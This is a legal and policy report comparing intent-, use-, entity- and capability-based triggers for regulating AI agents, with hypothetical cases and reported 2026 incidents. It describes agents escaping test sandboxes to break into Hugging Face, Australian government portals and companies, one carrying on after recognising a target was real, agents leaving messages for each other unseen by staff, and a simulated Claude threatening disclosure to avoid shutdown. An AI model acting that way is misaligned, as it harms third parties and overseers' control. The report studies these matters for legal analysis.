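# Intent-based and capability-based triggers for regulating AI agents

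## What a legal trigger is and how agents complicate it

A legal trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty, restriction or penalty apply. The trigger for a speeding fine is the car's speed, while the trigger for a murder conviction includes the killer's intent. Legislators and scholars disagree about which kind of trigger laws on artificial intelligence (AI) should use. Some want these laws to apply when a person does, or means to do, something harmful with a system. Others want them to apply once a system is able to do serious harm, whoever runs it and for whatever reason. AI agents have made the choice harder because they take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human supervision, and can choose a harmful step that nobody asked for.

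### The parts of a rule

A rule has a trigger, a duty that follows from it, and a party that the duty binds. Lawmakers can change any one of these without changing the others, though people who argue about whether to "regulate models" or "regulate uses" often conflate them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat the trigger separately and point out that the same trigger can carry light or stringent duties. They also describe mixed designs, in which a property of one model brings a company under the law but the duties cover the company's risky activities generally, including some unrelated to that model.

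Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, many systems count as high-risk because of their intended use, such as in education or the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The main design duties then fall on the company that provides the system, although the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Other duties apply to companies that provide general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A school admissions agent built on such a model could trigger the first set of duties for the company that provides the agent and the second for the company that provides the model.

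### Four kinds of trigger

An intent-based trigger depends on what a person meant, knew or should have known when they acted. Burglary tools are the classic example. Under New York's penal law on *Possession of burglar's tools*, owning a crowbar is a misdemeanor only when the circumstances show that the owner intends to use it for a break-in or a theft, or knows that someone else intends to.

A capability-based trigger depends on what a thing can do, regardless of who has it. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state legislatures that the Institute adopted in 1962, contains both an intent-based and a capability-based trigger. Section 5.06 prohibits possessing an instrument of crime "with purpose to employ it criminally". Section 5.07 bans bombs, machine guns, sawed-off shotguns and other "offensive weapons". Both offences are misdemeanors, but the burden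 of proof differs. Criminal purpose is part of the offence under Section 5.06, so the prosecution has to prove it. Under Section 5.07, the owner has to prove an innocent explanation, such as that the weapon was a curio or a stage prop. In *Commonwealth v. Adams* (1976), the Pennsylvania Superior Court called that state's version of the ban "very nearly absolute" and said it was aimed at the weapons themselves.

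Beyond the weapons it names, Section 5.07 covers only implements for serious injury that serve "no common lawful purpose", while a general-purpose AI model has thousands of lawful uses. A capability-based AI law therefore has to cover products that people have good reasons to own and sell, which probably helps explain why such proposals tend to require testing and safety plans rather than impose a ban. The trigger in such a law can be a direct measurement of a system's abilities or a proxy such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

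A use-based rule applies because of what someone uses a system for, such as hiring or hacking, regardless of how powerful the system is. New Jersey weapons law has a near equivalent, which makes it an offence to possess a weapon in circumstances "not manifestly appropriate" for its lawful uses. According to LexPlug's summary of *State v. Lee* (1984), the state's Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove any unlawful intent. Police had found a pair of scissors on Lee after a homeowner saw him leaning through a porch screen. The same scissors would have been legal in a sewing box. A 2022 British government paper took a use-based approach to AI, proposing to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Use and intent overlap, since people who use a system for hacking generally intend to hack.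 But a bank that screens loan applicants with AI can come under a use-based rule even if nobody intends any harm.

An entity-based trigger depends on features of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan use banking as the model, since many American financial institutions face different requirements according to their size. Drug regulation, by contrast, applies product by product. They say the two differ because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, which seldom happens to a pill after it leaves the factory. They think frontier AI is more like banking, and they offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

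### States of mind

Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires *mens rea*. The everyday word "intent" blurs several kinds of it, of which the Model Penal Code distinguishes four. Suppose a manager tells an agent to obtain a rival's price list, and the agent breaks into the rival's server to get it.

- The manager acted *purposely* if the break-in was what the manager wanted.
- The manager acted *knowingly* if the method was a matter of indifference but a break-in was, as the manager was aware, practically certain.
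- The manager acted *recklessly* on seeing a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a break-in and going ahead anyway.
- The manager acted *negligently* if that risk never came to mind but should have.

Recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so ordinary carelessness is not enough for a crime. Proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one, and where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. In this report, "intent-based trigger" covers all four mental states, including negligence. An intent-based law can therefore cover a harm that nobody wanted if somebody was reckless or negligent about it.

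Some of the Code's detailed provisions bear directly on agents. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe the opposite, so a user who did not look cannot always claim ignorance. When a crime requires purposely or knowingly causing a result, it normally does not cover a result the defendant never contemplated. The main exception is when the result involves the same kind of harm as the defendant contemplated and was not too remote or accidental. Courts will find this exception awkward to apply when an agent pursues a lawful goal in a bizarre way. The mental state must also belong to a "person", which the Code defines to include corporations where relevant, without mentioning machines.

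Strict liability means liability without proof of any of the four states. The Code confines it to minor "violations" that carry nothing worse than a fine, on the theory that regulators may penalise people without fault as long as the penalty carries no criminal condemnation. Neither strict liability nor a capability-based trigger depends on bad intent, but a capability-based trigger determines which systems the law covers, while strict liability makes fault irrelevant once someone has broken the rule. Even the outright weapons ban requires some *mens rea*, because under the Code possession counts only if the possessor knowingly acquired the weapon or was aware of having it for long enough to get rid of it. A legislature could also make every user of AI strictly liable for damage without setting a capability threshold.

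### Timing and fit

Most criminal law punishes people after they have done harm. Preventive rules apply earlier, as when a drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug. Preventive rules can be based on intent as well as capability. The burglary-tools statute, for example, is intent-based and applies before a break-in. It can apply that early because someone already has a plan that leaves evidence. When no person has a plan, prevention needs a different trigger.

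A preventive duty to test or contain a system also gives a later prosecution a legal basis, because the Code punishes a pure failure to act only where some law imposes a duty to act. Ball and Ramakrishnan add another reason to act early: officials and the public need evidence about dangerous properties before those properties appear.

A rule is overbroad when it covers systems or conduct that do not pose the risk it is aimed at, and underinclusive when it misses systems or conduct that do. A ban on daggers has both faults because it covers collectors, which is why the Code needs its defence for curios, and misses kitchen knives. The usual cause is a proxy, a fact that lawmakers write into the rule because it is easier to check than the danger they care about. When a legal rule relies on a proxy unsuccessfully, the Institute for Law & AI calls the result "governance misspecification". Ball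 and Ramakrishnan say that using a proxy is not in itself an objection to a rule, because the law uses proxies constantly. A proxy's value depends on how closely it tracks the danger, and for how long.

A guilty mind is also an imperfect guide to danger. Under the Code, a person can be guilty of an attempt that could never have succeeded. A court may reduce the charge, or in extreme cases dismiss it, when neither the conduct nor the person is a public danger. And a careful, honest user has none of the four mental states, even when their agent does serious damage.

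### What kind of fact about an agent?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI regulation has assumed static systems that affect the world through human users, and that agents break this assumption. Use-based rules are hard to apply to general-purpose agents because providers can hardly say in advance what the agents are for. Draft European Commission guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do, so the use-based rule would still depend partly on capability.

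A capability-based trigger has a different problem, which is that people use "capability" for at least four separate facts about an agent.

In the strict sense, a capability is something a system is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". On this account, a system can have capabilities it never uses. Propensity is how likely a system is to do something it is able to do. Two models may be equally good at breaking into servers, but only one might do so when it is denied access during a routine task. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers both capabilities and propensities. The law firm BCLP gives offensive cyber skills as an example of a capability listed in the code, and "lawlessness" as an example of a propensity.

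Affordances are the tools, permissions and access that a system has in a particular deployment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) mentions internet access and the means to run code or prompt other AI systems. In its account, a system's capabilities have a ceiling, and its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that ceiling. For example, even a model that is extremely good at hacking can't harm outside servers if it has no way to send anything out.

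Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats it as a design decision about the user's role, on a five-level scale from an operator who commands each sub-task to an observer who only monitors. The paper separates autonomy from the tools and information an agent has. In one of its examples, a program that scans new legislation and posts briefings unsupervised has high autonomy, even though it cannot alter any official record. Another program has extensive access but hardly any autonomy, because it updates a government database only when an official triggers each step.

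Writers on the subject do not agree on what these terms mean. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, defines "capabilities" as the actions that a system can autonomously execute with the tools it has, which combines autonomy and affordances. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) offers legislators a definition of automated decision-making as the ability to decide "without human involvement", which treats autonomy as an ability. If a statute defines "capability" as what the model can do without tools, its developer can test for it before release. If the definition includes tools, a system's capabilities may change whenever a customer connects a new one, and the developer may never find out.

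### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases pull these facts apart.

In Case A, a criminal tells a commercial agent to break into a hospital's network and copy the patient records. The agent finds a weak point, writes the attack code and runs it. The criminal chose the target and wanted the result, but did almost none of the work. Something close to this has already happened. According to the Irish Examiner, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against 30 organisations, and that 80% to 90% of the operations ran without human intervention.

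In Case B, an employee of a small retailer tells an agent to cut the company's cloud-computing bill. The agent has the company's passwords and an internet connection. It gets into another firm's poorly protected machines, moves the retailer's workload onto them and reports a saving. The employee wanted something lawful and knew nothing of the other firm. It is debatable whether the employee, or the company that deployed the agent, should have foreseen the intrusion.

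In Case C, a developer gives an unreleased agent a programming exercise inside a closed test environment. The agent finds a flaw in the environment, reaches the internet and takes files from an outside company's server. The agent has no customers or users, and the only people involved are the developer's staff, who believed the environment would contain it. The Cato Institute refers to recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their test environments.

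In Case D, someone who wants to disable a water utility's pumps splits the project into forty requests and spreads them across agents from several companies. One request is for an explanation of how a pump controller handles errors, and another is for a routine that changes its settings remotely. Each request looks like ordinary engineering. The harmful purpose is as definite as the criminal's in Case A, but only the person making the requests knows it, and no company sees more than a fragment of the work. Perhaps none of the agents could have carried out the whole project alone.

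## The argument for regulating uses and not models

People who want the law to regulate how AI systems are used, and not how they are built, rely on five premises: harm comes from acts, not artefacts; a general-purpose model has mostly lawful uses; a model's safety depends on where and how someone runs it; the law already forbids the harmful acts; and limits on models burden research, start-ups and open-weight release (publishing a model's trained parameters for anyone to download). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a version of this argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models. The premises are independent, and some writers accept one or two of them but still want capability-based rules.

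### Acts and artefacts

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares a model to a hammer. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't write special rules for making hammers. He adds that lawmakers did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, and instead held people responsible for how they used them. Perault wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter duties on developers.

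His history leaves out laws that regulate products themselves. Britain regulates how people drive and also requires seatbelts, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 pitch for British legislation. The Model Penal Code's ban on machine guns likewise applies before anyone fires one. Legislators regulate products when the design accounts for much of the danger, so the dispute is about whether that is true of AI models, as it is of cars, or not, as with hammers.

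An agent also differs from a hammer in that it can choose its target. In Case A the criminal chose the hospital, so punishing the act works much as Perault describes. In Case B the employee asked for a smaller cloud bill, and the agent chose to break in. A use-based rule could still help there, for example by requiring companies that give agents passwords to restrict which machines the agents can reach. Case C is harder to address with such a rule because the developer was only testing the agent.

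*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the incidents of summer 2026 were of this last kind. Experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so no customer could have misused them.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), two researchers at New York University, draw a different lesson from Anthropic's report that its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, they say they think it is practically impossible to get hard guarantees of good behaviour from the technology itself. They would use legislation and company self-monitoring to put guardrails around its use and consequences. That could address Case C only if "use" includes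 a developer's own testing. The rule would then bind developers before release, which is close to what MacCarthy and Beier want.

Some dangers also make little sense as problems of use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system that might blackmail or defraud its own user. Training would have produced that tendency, and the user would have little chance of detecting it.

### Mostly lawful uses

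Jeremy Howard, who develops open-source AI software, argues that a model's creator cannot prevent every harmful use of it, any more than the maker of a web browser or a calculator can. He warns that holding creators liable would leave general-purpose tools to big businesses with large legal teams (quoted in Willison, 2024). He would regulate applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Howard has a stake in the question, since developers who give their work away are the least able to afford such liability.

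Most uses of general-purpose models are lawful, which is a good reason not to ban the models. It is a much weaker reason not to require testing, because required testing would still allow every lawful use.

Generality also makes use-based rules harder to write. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that developers build a predictive system for an intended task, which they can express in specific training data. A regulator can then check whether the system does that task well. A generative model has no single intended task. Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count the end uses of a system like ChatGPT. According to openparliament.ca, he called regulating such a model use by use a losing game of "whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks. The Center for AI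 Policy, a group that campaigned for AI regulation, similarly said that sorting systems by use case worked when nearly all of them were narrow.

Howard's list of high-risk areas doesn't cover the retailer's agent in Case B, which controls costs. A legislator could add "managing cloud accounts" to the list, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

### Safety and context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed version of the context premise in *AI safety is not a model property*. They published it in their newsletter, and the Berkman Klein Center (2024), a Harvard research centre, circulated it that March. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will deploy it.

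Phishing is the main example in the argument for regulating uses. A phishing email may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The malicious content is on the web page behind the link, not in the email. The model never sees that page, so it could not reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write any emails. The same argument is applied to biological weapons, because most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist asks concern synthetic biology in general. On this view, defences should sit mainly where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

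Case D fits this argument well, since even a perfectly well-behaved model would have no grounds to refuse most of the forty requests.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim in ways that people who repeat the title sometimes leave out. They are writing mainly about misuse, and expect the argument to apply less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers didn't want. They also accept that models should refuse some requests in any context, such as those for child sexual abuse material. They still want people to test models for dangerous abilities, but because any model can be misused, they want the tests to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that discovers its model can hack would have to admit to releasing it knowingly.

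One of the abilities they want warning of is a complete automated attack, in which AI scans social media profiles, writes the phishing email, takes over the account, steals the data and hides the traces. An agent that does all this sets up the web page and logs in with the stolen password, so it has most of the context that a model writing only the email lacks. A criminal can still lie to the agent, perhaps by claiming that the hospital ordered a security test. But the argument from missing context is weaker for this agent than for a chatbot that only writes the email.

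Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment. He thinks blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes the more practical objection to model rules that no test before release can anticipate every task and setting, or tools that don't exist yet. This is a good reason not to rely on a single test, but a law could require repeated ones.

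The importance of context does not show that users should carry the duties, either. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se" and that widely deployed systems need continuous monitoring. But they expect frontier companies to build and control most of those systems, so they favor entity-based regulation.

### What existing law already forbids

Perault argues that laws on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices contain no exception for AI. On this view, prosecutors may need technical training and money, but new rules on building models would add nothing to a fraud case. *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, an article in Tech Policy Press, cites the American health-privacy law HIPAA as an example. Congress passed it before algorithms were common in healthcare, but it still governs how AI tools handle patient data.

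A stronger form of this premise became federal policy in March 2026. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress let states enforce their general laws against AI developers and users, but bar them from regulating AI development or penalising developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, compares the possible liability shield to the one that protects gun manufacturers. The framework would also restrict use-based rules, since states could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it. States would be left mostly with general law and few AI-specific rules on either models or uses.

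Whether regulating uses is enough depends on the harm. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier thinks existing law can handle "boring AI", such as scheduling tools and business analytics. With modest changes, he thinks it can also handle deepfakes and discrimination. But he wants mandatory testing and controls on particular capabilities when AI lets people do things that were previously impossible or open only to a few well-resourced actors, such as designing pathogens or running self-directed cyberattacks.

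Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) are more sceptical in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they stretch laws written for other industries and purposes to cover new technology, much as programmers build up "technical debt" when they take shortcuts that make every later change to their code harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency, an idea the White House framework explicitly rejects.

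Agents expose another gap in existing law, which handles Case A far better than Case B. In Case B, the break-in was illegal, but the offence may require knowledge that the employee lacked.

### Research, start-ups and open weights

Perault's economic argument is that rules on models protect incumbents, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law and start-ups can't. Frazier has the same worry about broad AI regulation. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado says a frontier law imposes a "compliance tax" when it covers developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

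Legislators can reduce the burden on start-ups by exempting them. California's SB 53, for example, applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue, as Maldonado notes. Open-weight release is harder to accommodate, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that other people run on their own machines. Requiring either would amount to banning open-weight release. However, *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, another Tech Policy Press article, points out that licence terms prohibiting harmful uses won't stop people who are already breaking the law.

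Narayanan and Kapoor would judge each risk separately, by how much an open model adds to what people can already do. In early 2024 they rated the added risk as low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. Their estimate for software flaws is probably out of date. According to Ritchie, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in 2026. Mythos isn't open-weight, but an open model with similar capabilities would add much more risk than the open models of 2024 did.

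### Texas HB 1709 and the burden of use-based rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute another assumption of the economic argument, that use-based rules are lighter than rules on models. They think use-based rules can be considerably more onerous because they cover more activities by more people, a view Ball had already endorsed in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. Their main example is the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which state representative Giovanni Capriglione filed as House Bill (HB) 1709 in December 2024.

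The bill was mainly about discrimination. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning any AI system that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision". A decision was consequential if it had a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to, or the cost or terms of, anything in thirteen categories, including jobs, housing, insurance, education and parole. How powerful the system was did not affect whether it counted as high-risk. Even calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers lost their exemption if they became a substantial factor in such a decision.

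A company that deployed a high-risk system would have had to:

- write an impact assessment every year, and another within ninety days of a substantial modification
- adopt a risk management policy before deployment
- tell consumers that they were dealing with an AI system, even if this was obvious
- report any discrimination it discovered to the authorities and the people affected

Developers would have had to give each deployer a written report on the system's limits, risks and training data. Fines would have ranged from $50,000 to $100,000 for each violation that a company failed to fix within thirty days of a warning, with higher fines for prohibited uses. The filed text requires deployers to write impact assessments, though Ball and Ramakrishnan say that developers, distributors and users would all have had to write them.

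They concede that such paperwork could be prudent for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, but they object to how broadly the word "decision" could be read. Suppose a business advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advert, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. That choice arguably has a material effect on access to an employment opportunity. If it counts as a decision, the algorithm is high-risk, and the business would plausibly need an impact assessment and a risk management plan to post the advert. They think the same requirements could conceivably apply to drafting the job description with a language model.

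The text of Capriglione's bill only partly supports this reading. The bill exempted small businesses, and the advertiser in the example is one, so the example needs a larger employer. The bill also required a "substantial factor" to weigh more heavily than any other factor in the decision. The algorithm passes that test if the decision is who sees the advert, but almost certainly fails it if the decision is whom to hire. The language model is even less likely to pass, since the employer's own requirements would usually matter more than the wording. An earlier draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, covered any system that was a "contributing factor", and the example would have fitted that version much better.

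It is unclear whether the bill even covered hiring. It listed employment among the consequential decisions, yet its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips expected significant implications for employers (*Texas Considers Sweeping AI Legislation*, 2025). Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, reads similar wording in the law Texas later enacted as excluding employment uses. A court might also have decided that the platform, not the advertiser, had deployed the algorithm. But the bill required courts to interpret it broadly, and a cautious employer would have had to pay a lawyer to work through these questions before posting an advert. That supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's broader point even if their reading of the bill is wrong.

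They expect costs like these to lead some companies to avoid AI altogether and others to move decisions about it up to senior management. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that most of the economic gain from a general-purpose technology comes from many people finding uses for it, which happens more easily when adoption is decentralised.

The bill would have exempted open-source developers only if they took reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use the system for high-risk purposes without substantially modifying it. The publisher of a general-purpose model probably could not do that. Another clause would have prohibited developing or deploying a system "capable of producing" certain unlawful sexual images, which is a capability-based trigger in a mostly use-based bill.

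HB 1709 never became law. FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, lists no action after the filing, and according to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0*, Capriglione replaced it in March 2025 with a slimmer bill that had no high-risk category. But Ball and Ramakrishnan counted at least a dozen states with proposals based on the same framework as HB 1709.

The example shows that use-based rules can be burdensome, though much of the burden came from the yearly paperwork and the thirteen categories. A law against using AI for fraud is also use-based and requires almost nothing of honest users. HB 1709 was aimed at discrimination and SB 1047 at catastrophe, so comparing their costs doesn't tell us which trigger prevents a given harm at lower cost. HB 1709's paperwork would have done nothing about the break-ins in Cases A and B, because neither involves a consequential decision about a consumer. The developer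 in Case C might have been protected, since HB 1709 barred civil penalties over systems that remained isolated from customers before deployment.

### One duty on the developer or thousands on users

Ritchie argues that regulating uses can impose a greater burden than regulating models. Suppose the government wants models to resist jailbreaking, or attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. It can ask the few companies that train frontier models to do this once, or it can ask thousands of businesses that build on those models, which lack the necessary expertise and access. Alex Engler wrote in Tech Policy Press in 2022 that a company that can reach a model only through its developer's online interface often can't evaluate it properly and pays for every test it runs.

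This works for properties that the developer controls, such as what a model knows about pathogens or whether it starts hacking when denied access, but not for discrimination in a bank's lending, which depends on the bank's data, its cut-offs and what its staff do with the score. Ritchie therefore wants rules for models as well as uses. Maldonado would also keep the two layers separate, with frontier laws for exceptional capabilities and other laws for harms from deployment.

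In Case B both layers could have helped. The developer could have trained the agent to stay out of other people's machines, which would have protected third parties from every customer's agent. The retailer could have limited the agent to its own cloud account, which the developer could not do from outside.

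## When an agent causes harm that nobody intended

Perault's comparison of a model to a hammer works because somebody swings the hammer, and a court can ask what that person meant to do. But someone who uses an agent chooses a goal and leaves most of the steps to the software. If one of those steps is a crime, perhaps nobody chose it. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that the more autonomous an agent is, the less we can ascribe responsibility for its actions to anyone else.

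A lack of intent does not always rule out criminal liability, because purpose is only one of the four mental states in the Model Penal Code. A person who never wanted a break-in may still have known about it or been reckless or negligent.

### Cases A and B

The criminal in Case A acted purposely. They picked the hospital and wanted the records, and using software to do the work doesn't change that. The same is true of the state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The agent did most of the work unsupervised, but the group's intent was plain, so a high degree of autonomy doesn't by itself remove human intent.

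Even in Case A, the criminal's purpose may not cover every harm the agent causes. Suppose the agent disables a monitoring system while inside the hospital's network, and a patient dies. The criminal wanted copies of records, and a death is a different kind of harm, so under the Code the criminal would not normally have caused it purposely or knowingly. A prosecutor would have to argue recklessness, on the ground that anyone who releases an agent into a hospital's network can see the risk to patients.

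In Case B the employee wanted a smaller cloud bill. Experiments have produced the same combination of a lawful goal and a harmful method. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in a simulated company and told it to pursue a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The agent found emails showing that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they relented, which no reasonable user would have intended.

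The employee in Case B did not act purposely. Nor did the employee act knowingly, unless the agent's log listed another company's machines and the employee decided not to look closer. Recklessness would require some awareness of the risk, for example if the agent had tried to enter other firms' machines a month earlier and the employee ran it again anyway. Without such a warning, the employee could only have been negligent, and an employee who gives a routine task to a commercial product has probably not departed grossly from reasonable care. A manager who gave the agent every company password and unrestricted internet access is more likely to have done so.

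Proving negligence might still not lead to a conviction. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional or knowing conduct, so a person who carelessly lets an agent break in does not commit an offence under it. In the most likely version of Case B, nobody has committed an offence under the Act, even though the break-in has a victim.

### Hacking tests that reached real companies

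Case C has several real counterparts. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI had asked its agents to solve ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests so it could measure their full ability. The agents got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of this. The agents also used four accounts on other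 services.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models on 20 July. When it published the technical report, it was still reviewing how it responds to misbehaviour during training and testing.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 of the company's own test runs and identifies six in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied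 the environment.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure.
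- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It was in talks with METR, an independent evaluator, about an outside review with access to all the transcripts. It also warns against reading much into the differences between the three models, since nobody designed the incidents as a comparison.

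A defender of use-based rules could fairly object that people asked for hacking in all these tests. The agents attacked the wrong target, but a human had chosen the type of act.

### Research tasks that became break-ins

That objection doesn't work for the other two incidents, in which the agents were apparently just looking things up.

RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the programming language Ruby, received more than 2,000 packages from an apparent attacker on 11 and 12 May 2026 and stopped new sign-ups for four days. At the time, The Hacker News (2026) quoted a description of the incident as a "major malicious attack" and said nobody knew who was behind it. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed it to agents that OpenAI was running internally. Hundreds of the packages had "oai"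 in their names. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, finds it more convincing that the packages fetched files similar to those fetched by agents that had tampered with disused wikis, and used similar methods. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents that tampered with the wikis were its own.

The packages collected public information from British local government websites. The agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys. Kitts and colleagues could examine only the published packages, so they could not establish whether the theft succeeded or why the agents acted this way. The agents' exact instructions are also unknown. OpenAI was investigating the report in mid-September (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). Willison points out that if the attribution is right, OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own records or found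 it and did not tell RubyGems.

The Australian breach is better established, because OpenAI has admitted it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 an agent researching public spending on medicines in an internal OpenAI exercise got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the portal contained private information but that the agents did not access anyone's medical records.

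OpenAI found the breach in mid-August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and others, counts four government systems that the model reached in June. OpenAI has since notified Australia of a sixth site, so the full extent may not be known yet. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that its models accessed the sites without authorisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the models had done so "in ways they were not directed to".

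Nobody seems to have asked for a break-in in either incident. Under a use-based rule, each would have counted as a research assistant doing research.

### Carelessness in Case C

There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted these intrusions or knew they were practically certain. Whether anyone was reckless or negligent depends on what the staff knew beforehand. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion gives an unusually detailed record of the warnings:

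- On 8 May, an agent that could not complete a spreadsheet task without internet access tried to get it, and failed.
- By 26 May, agents had succeeded in reaching the internet. Around then, an internal team saw some of this disallowed access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.
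- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and began blocking the routes they knew of.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and the compromise of Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

A prosecutor would emphasise the decision to resume two days after such a serious discovery. OpenAI could answer that it had closed the known routes and that the agents escaped through a separate flaw that nobody knew about. Recklessness also requires a person who was aware of the risk and disregarded it. Staff failed to notice for weeks that agents were leaving messages for one another, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). OpenAI says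 that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of those messages. What the leaders knew could matter a great deal in court. Under the Model Penal Code, a corporation is generally guilty of a serious crime only if its board or a senior manager took part in it or recklessly tolerated it, so an on-call engineer's knowledge of the risk may not be enough to convict the company.

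So recklessness looks hard to prove, but negligence is at least arguable. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

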